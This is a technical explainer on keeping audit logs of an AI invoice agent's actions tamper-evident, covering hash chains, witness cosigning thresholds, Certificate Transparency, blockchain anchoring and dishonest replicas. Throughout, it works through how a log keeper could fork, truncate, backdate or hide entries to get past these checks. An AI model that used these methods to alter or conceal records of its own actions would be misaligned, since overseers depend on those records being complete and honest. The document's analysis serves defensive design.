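For one company's invoice agent, it is cheaper for the company to keep the log itself and let outsiders check it than to have seven organisations vote on every payment. Suppose the company does this, with N1 to N7 now acting as witnesses. The witnesses store no entries, and each cosigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness saw. The company runs the agent, writes the entries and keeps the log, so the witnesses are useful only if they constrain a company that lies.

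### What a keeper can do to its own log

The company can hide call 412 in three ways, and a valid hash chain stops none of them. First, it can rewrite and re-sign the log in milliseconds, as shown earlier. Second, it can cut off the end of the log. If call 412 is the newest entry, the company can delete it and the chain ending at 411 is still valid. arcaeon-ledger, a small logging tool for agents, lists this first among the things a hash chain does not prove. If the company doesn't decide to hide the call until the evening, it can delete everything from 412 onwards and write 588 new entries that leave out the payment. Third, it can keep two versions of the log and show one to the bank and the other to the tax office.

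In each case, the log that a reader receives passes every check, and only a checkpoint held elsewhere can expose the company. A rewritten or shortened log does not match checkpoints from before the change, and a forked log does not match the checkpoints that other readers hold. The defence depends on who has these checkpoints and whether anyone compares them.

### Entries from before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, asked how well a machine can protect its own log if it only occasionally contacts a trusted one. In their scheme, the two machines share a secret key, A₀. The logging machine uses key A_j to compute an authentication code for entry j, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

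$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

An intruder who takes over after entry 700 finds only A₇₀₁. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to get A₄₁₂, so the intruder cannot produce a valid code for a false entry 412. The intruder can still delete the entry, but the trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and will detect the gap at the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing the deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

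Witnesses cannot protect entries written after a break-in. A designer can only choose how often the machine reports to the outside, and Schneier and Kelsey recommend matching that to how often one expects break-ins.

The scheme also relies on the logging machine to erase its old keys. In Schneier and Kelsey's example of an electronic wallet, tamper-resistant hardware keeps most attackers from reaching those keys. An invoice agent usually runs on a server that the company fully controls, so the company could save A₀ on the first day and forge any entry years later.

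An extension in the same paper comes closer to solving this by having several logging machines log each other's latest hashes. One captured machine then cannot rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting records it does not control.

### A keeper that nobody trusts

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) dropped the assumption that the log operator starts out honest. Their history tree is a Merkle tree that grows with the log. The operator signs a new root after every entry, and anyone can demand inclusion and consistency proofs.

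The tree reduced the amount of data outsiders needed to check the log. With a hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take an 800 MB extract, while the prototype tree returned a 3 KB proof. The prototype also added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would log a day's work by the invoice agent in less than a second.

Crosby and Wallach state that their system needs at least one incorruptible auditor. Some auditor must also check every root, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper with whatever it covers. The clients who submit entries must pass each new root to the auditors immediately, so that a client who later sides with the keeper cannot help to undo an old entry.

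That last requirement is awkward for the invoice agent because the client is the recorder, which belongs to the same company as the log. A dishonest company would not pass the roots on, so the outsiders have to insist on receiving them.

Even then, two auditors may hold roots from different versions. They have to exchange roots, or the keeper has to publish each root in one place that everyone reads, such as a blockchain.

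### Why browsers did not compare notes

Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues specified, tested on a large scale whether outside witnesses can keep a log operator honest. When a certificate authority submits a new certificate, the log operator returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period, typically a day. A browser accepts the certificate if it comes with enough of these promises, but does not normally check whether the operators fulfilled them.

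The first version of the standard, from 2013, expected clients to exchange checkpoints but left the method to a later document, whose draft expired without becoming a standard. One difficulty was privacy, because a browser that asks whether a log contains a certificate reveals which website its user visited. Another was that an attacker who shows someone a forked log may also control that person's internet connection and can then block the comparison. Clients also compare checkpoints only after the browser has accepted the certificate, so at best they detect an attack that has already worked.

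An intruder, as well as the log's operator, could mount such an attack. The designers of Sigsum, a transparency log for signed checksums, cite a flaw in a certificate log that let outsiders run their own code on it. An intruder might have signed log data and shown it only to a few isolated users.

The bank, the supplier and the tax office that read an invoice log are even less likely than browsers to compare root hashes, because they have no routine reason to send them to each other.

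### Cosigning a checkpoint

With witness cosigning, the comparison happens before anyone relies on the checkpoint. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a proposal for recording agents' actions, traces the idea to CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016. Its principle is that a varied group of witnesses should check and publicly log an authority's statement before any client accepts it. The reader then only has to count valid signatures, which it can do offline.

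Many current logs follow specifications from C2SP, a project for shared cryptographic standards. C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* fixes what a witness must check. In the toy tree from earlier, N1 last cosigned a log of four entries with root 76, and the company now has seven entries and root 66:

1. The company sends N1 the old length (4), the consistency proof (27) and its new signed checkpoint.
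2. N1 checks the company's signature against a public key it already holds.
3. N1 checks that 4 is the length it last cosigned. If it is not, N1 returns the length it has on record and signs nothing.
4. N1 joins 76 with 27, gets 66 and compares this with the new root.
5. N1 saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature that includes the time.

N1 has to finish each request before it starts saving another. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could leave the shorter log on record, without entries that N1 had already cosigned. Losing its saved state would be worse, because a witness restored from an old backup will cosign a second version of everything logged since that backup. Any count of dishonest witnesses should therefore include such a witness, even if the people who run it are honest.

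Niels Möller (2022) argued on Sigsum's mailing list that a reader with a single cosignature has to assume it is the first one the witness ever gave for this log. Under that assumption, the cosignature shows only that the witness has seen this checkpoint and will notice if the log operator later tries to erase what the checkpoint covers. To confirm that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, the reader needs cosignatures from the same witness on both versions.

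The work is light enough for volunteers, since a witness only stores one checkpoint per log and checks a short list of hashes. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds witnesses to a directory of encryption keys with 43 lines of code and less than a second of delay. At that speed, the invoice agent's company could obtain cosignatures after every payment instead of every hundredth entry. It would then have about a second, rather than about two hours, to alter entry 412 unnoticed.

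C2SP only requires witnesses to keep the latest checkpoint. If the tax office wants to check a six-year-old entry against the checkpoint from the day it was logged, someone else must have kept that checkpoint.

### How many cosignatures are enough?

Suppose readers require k cosignatures from a list of n witnesses, up to f of whom are dishonest. To fork the log, the company needs two conflicting checkpoints with k cosignatures each. Two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, by the same count as for replicas. An honest witness cannot belong to both groups, because neither checkpoint extends the other. A fork is therefore impossible if

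$$2k - n > f$$

The dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign, so the log can make progress only if

$$k \le n - f$$

Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1, as with replicas. The company does not count towards f because it is already assumed to be lying.

A rule of three out of seven keeps the log working with four witnesses offline, but 2 × 3 − 7 is −1, so two groups of three need not share a witness. The company can send the 48,000 version to N1, N2 and N3 and the 4,800 version to N4, N5 and N6. All six are honest, and they cosign because each sees a log that only grows. The bank and the tax office then both receive checkpoints with three genuine cosignatures. If someone later compares these checkpoints, the company's signatures on them prove that it signed two conflicting versions, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

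The company does not have to plan this in advance. If it has used only N1, N2 and N3 all year, the other four witnesses have no checkpoint on record, so they will accept a rewritten history of the whole year as a new log.

Requiring agreement from five of seven witnesses gives the same protection as it did with replicas. Two dishonest witnesses cannot fork or stop the log, but three can do either.

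Real lists are often shorter. Valsorda's key directory requires two of three witnesses, and Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* includes a test policy with the same rule, chosen for reliability according to a comment in the file. Under this rule, one dishonest witness is enough for a fork (2 × 2 − 3 = 1). The directory's three witnesses belong to TrustFabric (a team at Google), the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the directory. Geomys could give one version to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and cosign both. That hardly matters in a demonstration that uses test witnesses, but a company that copied the rule for its audit log, with itself as one of the three witnesses, would gain no protection against its own forks.

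### Monitors and old checkpoints

Transparency logs also need monitors, who read the whole log to look for entries that should not be there. Readers can require fewer cosignatures if monitors collect more. In Valsorda's example, readers require three of ten, so monitors need eight.

The same counting explains the figure. A group of k and a group of m witnesses share at least k + m − n, and this must exceed f. For three and eight out of ten, the overlap is one witness, so Valsorda's rule works only if every witness is honest. With one dishonest witness, the monitors need nine cosignatures, and with two they need all ten. For the seven witnesses here, the numbers are:

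| Cosignatures readers require | Monitors need, if all witnesses are honest | If one is dishonest | If two are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If a monitor requires cosignatures from all seven witnesses, any one of them can block it by not cosigning. The monitor also needs a way to get the extra cosignatures, and C2SP's specification still lists the mechanism for that as unfinished.

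The company can also hide a payment from the tax office by giving it an old checkpoint, from just before call 412, while giving the bank the current one. The old checkpoint has five genuine cosignatures, so the tax office sees a valid log in which the payment has not happened yet. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes, points out that nobody can later prove misbehaviour by the log or a witness, since the two checkpoints do not conflict. The proposed remedy is a timestamp that witnesses roughly verify, so that a monitor such as the tax office can reject a checkpoint that is too old. Valsorda left this check out at first and later added it in fifteen lines. It works only if the tax office knows how often to expect a new checkpoint, even on days when the agent does nothing.

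### Readers with different lists

The threshold also assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. Möller describes the extreme case, in which a client and a monitor trust entirely different witnesses. The operator can then show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing.

Overlapping lists can fail too. Suppose the bank trusts N1 to N7, the tax office trusts N4 to N10, and both require five of their seven. The lists share four witnesses, but the company can still collect the bank's five cosignatures from N1 to N5 and the tax office's five from N6 to N10, again without any witness being dishonest. This is possible because the lists name ten witnesses in total, so two groups of five need not overlap. If the lists shared six witnesses, they would name only eight in total, and any two groups of five would have at least two members in common, which is enough to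 withstand one dishonest witness.

Möller also suggests hiding the witness's identity until the keeper has committed to a checkpoint, which would make forks harder to organise. A company that did not know whether N3 or N6 was asking could not reliably give each the version meant for it. In C2SP's protocol, however, the keeper contacts each witness, so it always knows which one it is talking to.

### True entries and missing ones

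Witnesses check only that a log grows consistently. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses could not tell whether an entry refers to legitimate firmware. If the invoice agent's recorder logs a payment of 48,000 euros as 4,800, or leaves it out, all seven witnesses will still cosign the log's checkpoint.

In the systems that use witnesses today, somebody else can recognise a bad entry. The Go checksum database, which Google runs, stores a digest of every version of the software modules that Go programmers share. As Trail of Bits explains in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), an attacker who releases a malicious version of a module cannot hide its entry. The module's real author can spot a release they never made. Users of Valsorda's directory know which keys they uploaded.

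The bank and the supplier know how much money moved in call 412, but neither will read the company's log unless the company gives them access and they have a reason to look. Without such readers, witnesses preserve a log that nobody has examined. Witnesses also cannot recover entries that the company refuses to hand over, because they never had them.

### The networks in 2025 and 2026

An early witness network, OmniWitness, covered the Go checksum database, Sigsum, and Sigstore (a project for signing open-source software). Its successor, ArmoredWitness, uses small dedicated devices, and custodians around the world hold fifteen of them. Transparency.dev counts all fifteen as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates the network. For a reader worried about TrustFabric, they therefore count as one witness.

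Sigstore's developers have worked on a format that can express this. In a proposed change to the file that tells clients whom to trust, project collaborator haydentherapper describes two levels of quorum, one among witnesses in the same trust domain and another among the domains. As of October 2025, Sigstore had not yet moved its clients to Rekor v2, the new version of its log, but planned to by early 2026.

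Many public witnesses were still experimental in the first half of 2026. TrustFabric and IPng Networks, a Swiss network operator, were running testing and staging witnesses while they prepared production ones. Transparency.dev warns that the development witnesses may be reset without notice, which would erase their record of what they have signed. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* tells users to expect bugs and says that no one will be woken if the service fails. IPng Networks promises to support its testing witness until December 2029, but a tax authority may need to verify an invoice after that date.

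### Witnesses for agent logs

Several proposals for agent logs include witnesses, but the meaning of the term varies. halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a hash-chained file. Its checks need no secret key, so anyone who can write to the file can change a record and recompute the hashes. An outside witness therefore periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the operator later deletes one of those records, the file will no longer match the stored values.

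The count and hash stored with the witness protect only the records that existed when the witness received them. A payment that the recorder skipped changes neither value. The documentation's claim that they prove completeness is therefore too strong, although it acknowledges that an operator may never write a record.

The witness also cannot tell from two numbers whether the latest hash extends the one before, so someone has to compare the complete file with the stored values later. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for logs that their producers keep themselves, distinguishes registering a checkpoint from confirming continuity. A witness that only registers a checkpoint confirms that it existed at a certain time. To confirm continuity, the witness must check the new checkpoint against the last one it accepted from that log.

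The *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026), a draft by George G that expires on 11 October 2026, defines no outside witness. Its "witness root" is a hash of the files from one agent run, including the calls that the agent's rules blocked. Whoever runs the agent can edit the files and compute a new root. The draft recommends registering the root with an outside transparency service, but only after the run has finished, so that party could see the results before deciding which runs to register. Mih's draft has a related gap. Mih concedes that a producer may keep a second log that it never shows to anyone.

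The proposals also disagree on who should run the witnesses. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* advises operators to spread a quorum over several systems that they control. This guards against an intruder who captures one of them, but not against the operator. Mih rules out such witnesses as mere copies and requires a producer to name the independent ones it relies on. Kuan intends to finance halo-record with a hosted witness service. He says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that vendors will volunteer for this because it helps them close deals, though his users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. A hosted witness would be independent of each vendor's servers, but it would depend on fees from the companies it checks.

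The company's bank, insurer and accounting firm could also serve as witnesses. They have reasons to want an honest log, and the work would take few resources. Public witnesses could fill the remaining places. Valsorda's directory joined the public network with a declared maximum of 1,440 requests a day, which would cover a checkpoint after each of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily calls. However, the log's readers should choose the witnesses together. A company that picks its own seven witnesses can pick three that will collude with it, and a bank and a tax office that each draw up their own list may choose the disjoint groups that allow a fork.

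## Does anchoring in a public blockchain remove the need for trust?

If a company publishes its checkpoints where anyone can read them, its readers may not need to choose witnesses. Anchoring means publishing a log's hash on a medium that the log's keeper does not control. The usual medium is a public blockchain, a replicated log that anyone can read, and can add to for a fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder around this idea. They claim that an outsider can then check a record without trusting the operator, and without the parties agreeing on an intermediary beforehand.

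### From entry 412 to the blockchain

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches of 100 and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. Call 412 belongs to the fifth batch, entries 401 to 500. The recorder hashes the root of that batch, M₅, together with the value it published for the fourth batch:

$$R_5 = H(M_5 \parallel R_4)$$

The sign ∥ means the two values are placed end to end. The company sends the 32-byte value R₅ and a hash of R₄ to the blockchain. A short program there, called a smart contract, stores both with the batch number, the sender's address and the time of the block. No part of the entry goes on the blockchain.

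With the toy function from earlier, a batch holding only calls 411 to 414 would have a root of 76. If R₄ were 20, the published value would be 45 (760 + 60 + 1 = 821, which leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 97). If somebody later reduced the amount in call 412 to 4,800 euros, the root would become 51 and the recomputed value would be 86, which does not match the 45 on the blockchain.

To check entry 412, an auditor needs the entry's record, seven hashes from the batch's tree, R₄ and access to the blockchain. The links between batches also let an auditor detect a missing batch, because the next published value depends on it.

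The system is fast enough for an invoice agent. Most entries took 48 microseconds, but every hundredth took up to about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the batch and sign an anchor. Each entry needed 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 for a plain text log.

### What the tamper test allowed the attacker to do

Besides the edits and forks described earlier, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested deletions and reorderings on their log of 10,000 synthetic entries, trying each attack ten times. The hash chain alone caught 90% of the edits, 90% of the deletions, and all of the reorderings. Merkle batches raised the rate for edits and deletions to 100%, but only anchoring caught the forks. There were no false alarms.

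These were single deterministic runs, so 100% means ten out of ten. Repeating them would probably change little, since comparing the same two hashes always gives the same answer. The results depend much more on what the attacker could do.

The verifier missed the edit to the last entry with the chain but caught it with Merkle batches, because the entry's hash no longer matched the one stored when the batch closed. However, the stored hashes are on the operator's machine, so a company that changes call 412 can rebuild the tree for the fifth batch, compute a new R₅ and do the same for every later batch. At the speeds measured, that takes about 50 milliseconds for the rest of the day's log. Without an anchor or an outside copy, the detection rate for edits would then fall from 100% to zero.

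Microsoft's *Merkle chain for audit tamper evidence*, a design note for a similar agent log, states that the chain does not protect against replacement of the entire log unless it is anchored externally. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their detection rates apply only to the evidence available in the test.

The log's length also helped because 10,000 entries fill exactly 100 batches, so even the last entry was in a closed batch. In a log of 10,050 entries, the last 50 would not yet have a root unless the recorder closed the batch early.

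The fork test anchored one version of the log, created a second version with a separate recorder, and checked the second against the first version's anchors. Different entries produce different hashes, so a perfect score was almost certain. The verifier was also given the genuine anchors from the start, whereas an auditor in a real dispute would have to establish which anchors were genuine.

### Cost and delay

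Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of an anchor on the test network of Base, a layer-2 network. Such a network processes transactions itself and posts their data to Ethereum in batches, which is much cheaper than using Ethereum directly. An anchor used 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work for which users pay. They assumed a price of 30 billionths of an ether per unit on Ethereum and 2,500 dollars per ether:

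$$91{,}800 \times 30 \times 10^{-9} \times 2{,}500 \approx 6.89 \text{ dollars}$$

Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors. This would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a layer-2 network with an assumed gas price 3,000 times lower. The paper measures the gas used but assumes the prices, and it describes the dollar figures as illustrative.

At one entry a second, a batch of 100 leaves its first entry exposed for about 100 seconds. Batches of ten reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95. The invoice agent produces entries much more slowly, so call 412 has no anchor until entry 500 arrives at noon. At the assumed layer-2 price, the company could anchor each of its 1,000 daily calls separately for about $840 a year.

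These exposure times cover only the wait for a batch to fill. The anchor then has to become permanent, which takes longer. Optimism's *Transaction finality* and Base's *Transaction finality* give these typical times for their networks:

| Stage | Optimism's main network | Base | Who could still remove the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a layer-2 block | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | The network's sequencer |
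| Data in an Ethereum block | A few minutes | 2 minutes | Whoever can replace recent Ethereum blocks |
| Ethereum block final | 15 to 30 minutes | 20 minutes | Whoever can break Ethereum's finality |

A window of 10 seconds is therefore realistic only for a reader who trusts the sequencer, the machine that orders a layer-2 network's transactions. For anyone else, the window is at least a few minutes longer.

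An auditor who relies on the anchor for call 412 still has to trust that the blockchain will keep the anchor, that the sequencer will include it, that it comes from the right contract, that somebody will notice if anchors are late, and that a copy of the entry survives.

### The sequencer

According to Chainstack, a company that sells access to blockchains, Base has a single sequencer, run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. To replace an anchor within its first two minutes, the invoice company would have to get Coinbase's help or break into its systems. Base reports that fewer than 0.00000002% of its transactions have ever been reordered or removed, and none after their data reached Ethereum. This is a good record, but the sequencer could still treat one customer differently.

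Arbitrum's *Finality and chain reorganizations* describes the first confirmation on that layer-2 network as a promise from the sequencer, which can still break it. The sequencer signs the order of transactions, so a contradictory order would be public proof of cheating, but an auditor can use that proof only if somebody has kept the first signature.

A sequencer can also ignore an anchor. Arbitrum lets users submit a transaction through an inbox on Ethereum instead, which forces the network to include it eventually. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on such mechanisms, so they need only assume that a hostile sequencer cannot delay an anchor for too long. On networks that use Optimism's standard settings, data may take up to 12 hours to reach Ethereum, and the invoice agent makes 500 calls in that time.

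### When a blockchain replaces its recent blocks

Some blockchains, including Bitcoin, let computers called miners compete to add blocks, and everyone follows the chain that took the most computing work. A miner with enough computing power can build a different chain in secret and then publish it. If the secret chain took more work than the public one, it replaces the public chain's most recent blocks, which is called a reorganisation.

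In August 2020, attackers did this three times to Ethereum Classic, a smaller blockchain that had split from Ethereum. The first two reorganisations were 3,693 and 4,000 blocks long (The Block, *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack*, 2020). The third replaced more than 7,000, or about two days of mining.

Suppose the invoice company had anchored R₅ on Ethereum Classic at noon on the day of the payment, and the third attack had removed the block containing it a day later. An honest company would submit R₅ again, but the new block would have a later timestamp, so the blockchain would no longer show that the entry existed at noon that day.

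A dishonest company could submit a different R₅, computed from a log in which call 412 is 4,800 euros. Agent Flight Recorder treats the first anchor that a sender publishes for a batch as the valid one, and the false anchor would be the first on the new chain. The company could do this even if someone else carried out the attack. To expose the change, an auditor would need a copy of the original signed transaction from someone who had kept it.

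An attacker can replace blocks without controlling most of a blockchain's computing power. In 2025, the blockchain project Qubic claimed to have taken over 51% of the mining on the cryptocurrency Monero. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) identified the blocks Qubic mined by combining data from Monero nodes, Qubic's mining pool and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic's share averaged 23.38% and never reached a majority over a full day, although it briefly exceeded half in some hours. Even so, Monero discarded more blocks and had deeper reorganisations while Qubic was most active.

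Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper on Bitcoin explains why a minority can succeed. If an attacker has a share α of the computing power, with α below one half, and starts z blocks behind, the probability of ever catching up is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^z$$

An attacker who is six blocks behind with 23.38% of the mining power has about a 0.08% chance of catching up. Lee and Kim estimated that Qubic's share was 38% during one short period, which raises the chance to 5.7%. Repeated attempts add to the risk. An auditor who waits for six more blocks therefore relies on an assumption about the strongest miner's share, which may be unknown at the time.

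Since 2022, Ethereum has used validators instead of miners. Validators deposit ether and vote on blocks, and a block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. By the same counting as for replicas, two conflicting blocks could both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits voted for both. To discourage this, the protocol can destroy the deposits of validators who do it. An auditor who relies on Ethereum still needs an honest quorum, but that quorum is much larger than one drawn from seven organisations.

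Public blockchains differ greatly in how much trust they require. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, observe that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while other blockchains have had repeated ones. They also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". A usable trust assumption would specify the blockchain and how long the auditor waits, for example until Ethereum has finalised the block containing the anchor.

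### Does anchoring need an agreed intermediary?

Bindschaedler and colleagues base their claim about intermediaries on a comparison of five ways to commit to a log:

| Method | What the parties must agree on first | Who can check the record | What survives if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Not applicable | The operator | Nothing |
| Hash signed by the operator | How to recognise the signer's key | Anyone with the public key | The hash, if the operator delivered it |
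| Transparency log | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof | The commitment, if others hold copies |
| Timestamping authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | The commitment, if others hold copies |
| Public blockchain | Nothing | Anyone with the entry and the proof | The commitment |

The "nothing" in the last row applies only to the place where the hash appears. The parties still need to know which contract to read and which sender account represents the company. Suppose the company runs two contracts from separate accounts. It anchors a log that records the payment as 48,000 euros in one contract, and a log that records it as 4,800 euros in the other. A year later, it shows the bank the first contract and the supplier the second. Both anchors date from the right day, and each log matches its anchor. The rule that the first anchor counts does not help, because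 it applies only to anchors from the same sender. At the assumed prices, a second set of layer-2 anchors would cost the company less than ten dollars a year.

To prevent this, the supplier must learn the contract's address and the sender's identity before the dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest publishing both in a manifest that the operator signs. The supplier then needs a way to recognise the operator's key, the same requirement the table lists for a signed hash. An address is easier to agree on than an institution, since the company could print it in its supply contract, but the two parties must still agree on it in advance.

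Once the contract address is fixed, anyone can look up every anchor the company has sent to that contract on the blockchain. This is an advantage over a timestamping authority, which signs a hash with the time and returns it to whoever asked, but does not have to publish a list of the hashes it has signed. With such an authority, the company could get valid timestamps for two versions of the log and show only one.

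The experiments do not compare anchoring with these alternatives. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, the logs could settle the question in all five configurations tested, but a neutral outsider could verify them only in the anchored one. The other four had no outside commitment. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a test against signed hashes or timestamps for future work.

Others see the blockchain as one option among several. Brömme also anchors in a blockchain but expects timestamping services, transparency logs and ledgers with known members to offer similar properties under different trust assumptions. In the draft internet standard *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator signs each record and an independent "evidence custodian" keeps the log, so everyone has to accept the custodian.

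Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. The invoice company, its bank and the tax office are probably in that position. Anchoring in a blockchain makes more sense if the company's agent delegates work to the agent of a firm the company has never dealt with.

### Late anchors and missing entries

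A company that has not decided whether to hide call 412 can hold back the noon anchor. Waiting until seven in the evening gives it seven more hours to rewrite the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues emphasise that their design does not depend on an honest watcher, unlike systems in which somebody must challenge a false claim before a deadline. This is true once an anchor is on the blockchain, but they acknowledge that a watcher is necessary for strategic delays.

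An auditor could still detect the delay a year later, because the block's timestamp would be seven hours after the batch should have closed. By then, the company could blame an outage or high fees. A watcher who notices the delay at ten past twelve can ask for the entries immediately, when the company has had little time to change them.

The schedule has to be strict enough to make a delay obvious. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using larger batches when fees rise, which would give the company an excuse to anchor late. A fixed deadline, such as one anchor every hour even if the agent has done nothing, is harder to evade. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest that operators put down a deposit, which anyone who proves misbehaviour could claim. A missed hourly deadline would be easy to prove, since the contract records when each anchor arrived.

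An anchor cannot recover a lost entry or create one for a payment that bypassed the recorder. An encrypted copy held elsewhere cannot be read until the company releases the key for that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore call for the operator to make a separate agreement on storage and disclosure with its business partners or regulator. A supply contract that names the anchoring address could also specify who keeps the encrypted copies and when the company must release a key.

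## What can one dishonest logging node change?

Suppose N1 to N7 are replicas again, at most two are dishonest, and every reader requires five signatures. Nobody can then get a second version of entry 412 accepted, because that would take three colluding replicas. Depending on its role, a dishonest node can still delay the entry, place it in a misleading order, give it a false time or keep it out of an auditor's search results.

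### An ordinary replica

Node N5 votes on entries and responds to queries about them. Its administrator can refuse to hand over entry 412 and blame a failed disk, but the tax office can then request the entry from N1 or N2. A refusal therefore achieves little as long as several organisations hold full copies.

N5 could instead serve an outdated log. At ten o'clock, seven minutes after the payment, it might show the tax office a log that ends at entry 411, with genuine signatures throughout. Asking three replicas guarantees at least one honest answer, but an honest replica on a slow connection may not have the payment yet either. Five replies are enough, because at least three honest replicas signed entry 412 before it became final, and any five of the seven replicas include at least one of them (3 + 5 − 7 = 1). A year later, the honest replicas will have caught up, so three replies will be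 enough.

### The leader

A dishonest leader that stops responding is soon replaced, but it can keep its position by continuing to run the log and omitting only selected entries. The other replicas will not detect an omission if the recorder sent the entry only to the leader.

The recorder can prevent this by sending the entry to f + 1 replicas, here three. At least one of them is honest and forwards the entry to all the others, and the honest replicas start a timer. If N1 does not propose the entry before the timer runs out, the five honest replicas replace N1. With a timeout of ten seconds, two dishonest leaders in a row can delay the entry by about twenty seconds.

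A dishonest leader can slow the log without triggering the timeout by waiting nine seconds before proposing each entry. Some protocols therefore change the leader on a fixed schedule, even if no timeout has occurred. If seven replicas take equal turns, two dishonest ones can delay only two sevenths of the entries.

The recorder's hash chain also helps, because entry 413 contains the hash of entry 412. If N1 withholds 412 but logs 413, the gap is visible. To hide the gap, N1 would have to withhold every later entry from the recorder too. All of this assumes that the company running the recorder wants the entry in the log. If the company colludes with N1, it can avoid sending the entry to any other node.

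N1 has more freedom to reorder entries from different sources. Suppose the authorization server logs the withdrawal of grant 2209 at 09:53:15, two seconds before the harness logs a payment under that grant. If N1 places the payment before the withdrawal, the payment looks authorised. The replicas' signatures guarantee that everyone sees the same order, but that order may be wrong.

In some protocols, each replica reports the order in which it received the entries, and the leader has to follow the majority. Even honest replicas may disagree about the order of events two seconds apart. One majority can report A before B, another B before C, and a third C before A, in which case the log has to present all three entries as simultaneous.

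### A node that assigns times

The recorder dated entry 412 at 09:53:17, but it could have written any other time. Readers may therefore prefer the time at which the log received the entry. Figuera relies on this in Sello, a design in which the services that an agent calls sign receipts and send them to a public log. If someone discovers that a service's key was stolen, the key goes on a list of revoked keys. Auditors then reject every receipt signed with that key that the log received after the revocation. If the key was revoked on Tuesday and a thief signs a receipt on Wednesday but dates it Monday, auditors still reject it, because the log recorded receiving it on Wednesday.

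This rule gives an attacker a reason to falsify the log's timestamps. A log operator who works with the thief can date the receipt Monday. Checkpoints that include the witnesses' own timestamps limit the damage. If witnesses cosigned the log at 09:36, when it had 400 entries, and again at noon, when it had 500, entry 412 must have arrived between those times, and the log operator can shift its timestamp only within that range.

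Replicas can narrow the range of possible timestamps by taking the median of their clocks. Each of five replicas adds its own time to its vote, and the middle reading becomes the official time. Suppose two dishonest replicas report 08:00, while three honest ones report 09:53:17, 09:53:18 and 09:53:19. The middle reading is 09:53:17. It always falls within the range of the honest readings if at most two of the five are false, but three dishonest replicas could choose any time.

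The median timestamp shows when the entry reached the replicas, which may be long after the payment. If the company submits the entry at seven in the evening, every honest replica will record that time. It is easier to show that an entry was not written before its stated time. If entry 412 contains the hash of the 09:36 checkpoint, nobody can have written it before that checkpoint existed.

### The administrator

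The administrator of N5 can install software that signs whatever it receives, copy the node's key, or restore the node from a backup that predates its latest votes. Any of these makes N5 a dishonest node, and the quorum allows for two dishonest nodes. The danger is greater when one administrator can push software updates to three organisations' nodes, because that person counts as three dishonest nodes, more than the quorum allows for.

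Whoever controls the list of valid keys has similar power without access to any node. In Sello, a single operator signs a file that links each key to a service, and readers may rely on a stored copy for up to 24 hours. An administrator who controls this file could add their own key under the bank's name and sign receipts that the bank never issued. They could also declare that the bank had lost control of its real key at 09:00 on the day of call 412. Auditors would then reject the bank's genuine receipt, because the log recorded it at 09:53. Figuera calls the file a stopgap unsuitable for production.

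The bank could expose either change by checking the file, and an auditor could by comparing the file with an older copy. Requiring five signatures for changes to keys and software versions, as for changes of members, would be safer because one administrator could then propose a change but not make it alone.

### Ten results out of twenty

The tax office might ask N5 for only part of the log, such as every payment to one supplier in a given year. If there are twenty and N5 returns ten, each of the ten comes with a valid inclusion proof, and nothing in the reply shows that the others exist. Figuera describes this gap in Sello, where an agent's owner looks up receipts by a hash of the agent's authorization token.

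An honest node can give the same incomplete reply if its search index lacks entries that the log contains. Rekor, the Sigstore log that Sello uses, does not index arbitrary fields, so searching by token may need additional infrastructure. The owner may also search one log when the receipt is in another. Figuera proposes three remedies, but Sello's first version includes none of them.

With signed answers, N5 signs a statement that its ten results are complete for a log of a given length. N5 can still lie, but if the supplier later produces entry 412 with an inclusion proof for that length, anyone can see that the signed statement was false. The tax office therefore relies either on N5's honesty or on someone else who has the missing entry and learns what N5 claimed.

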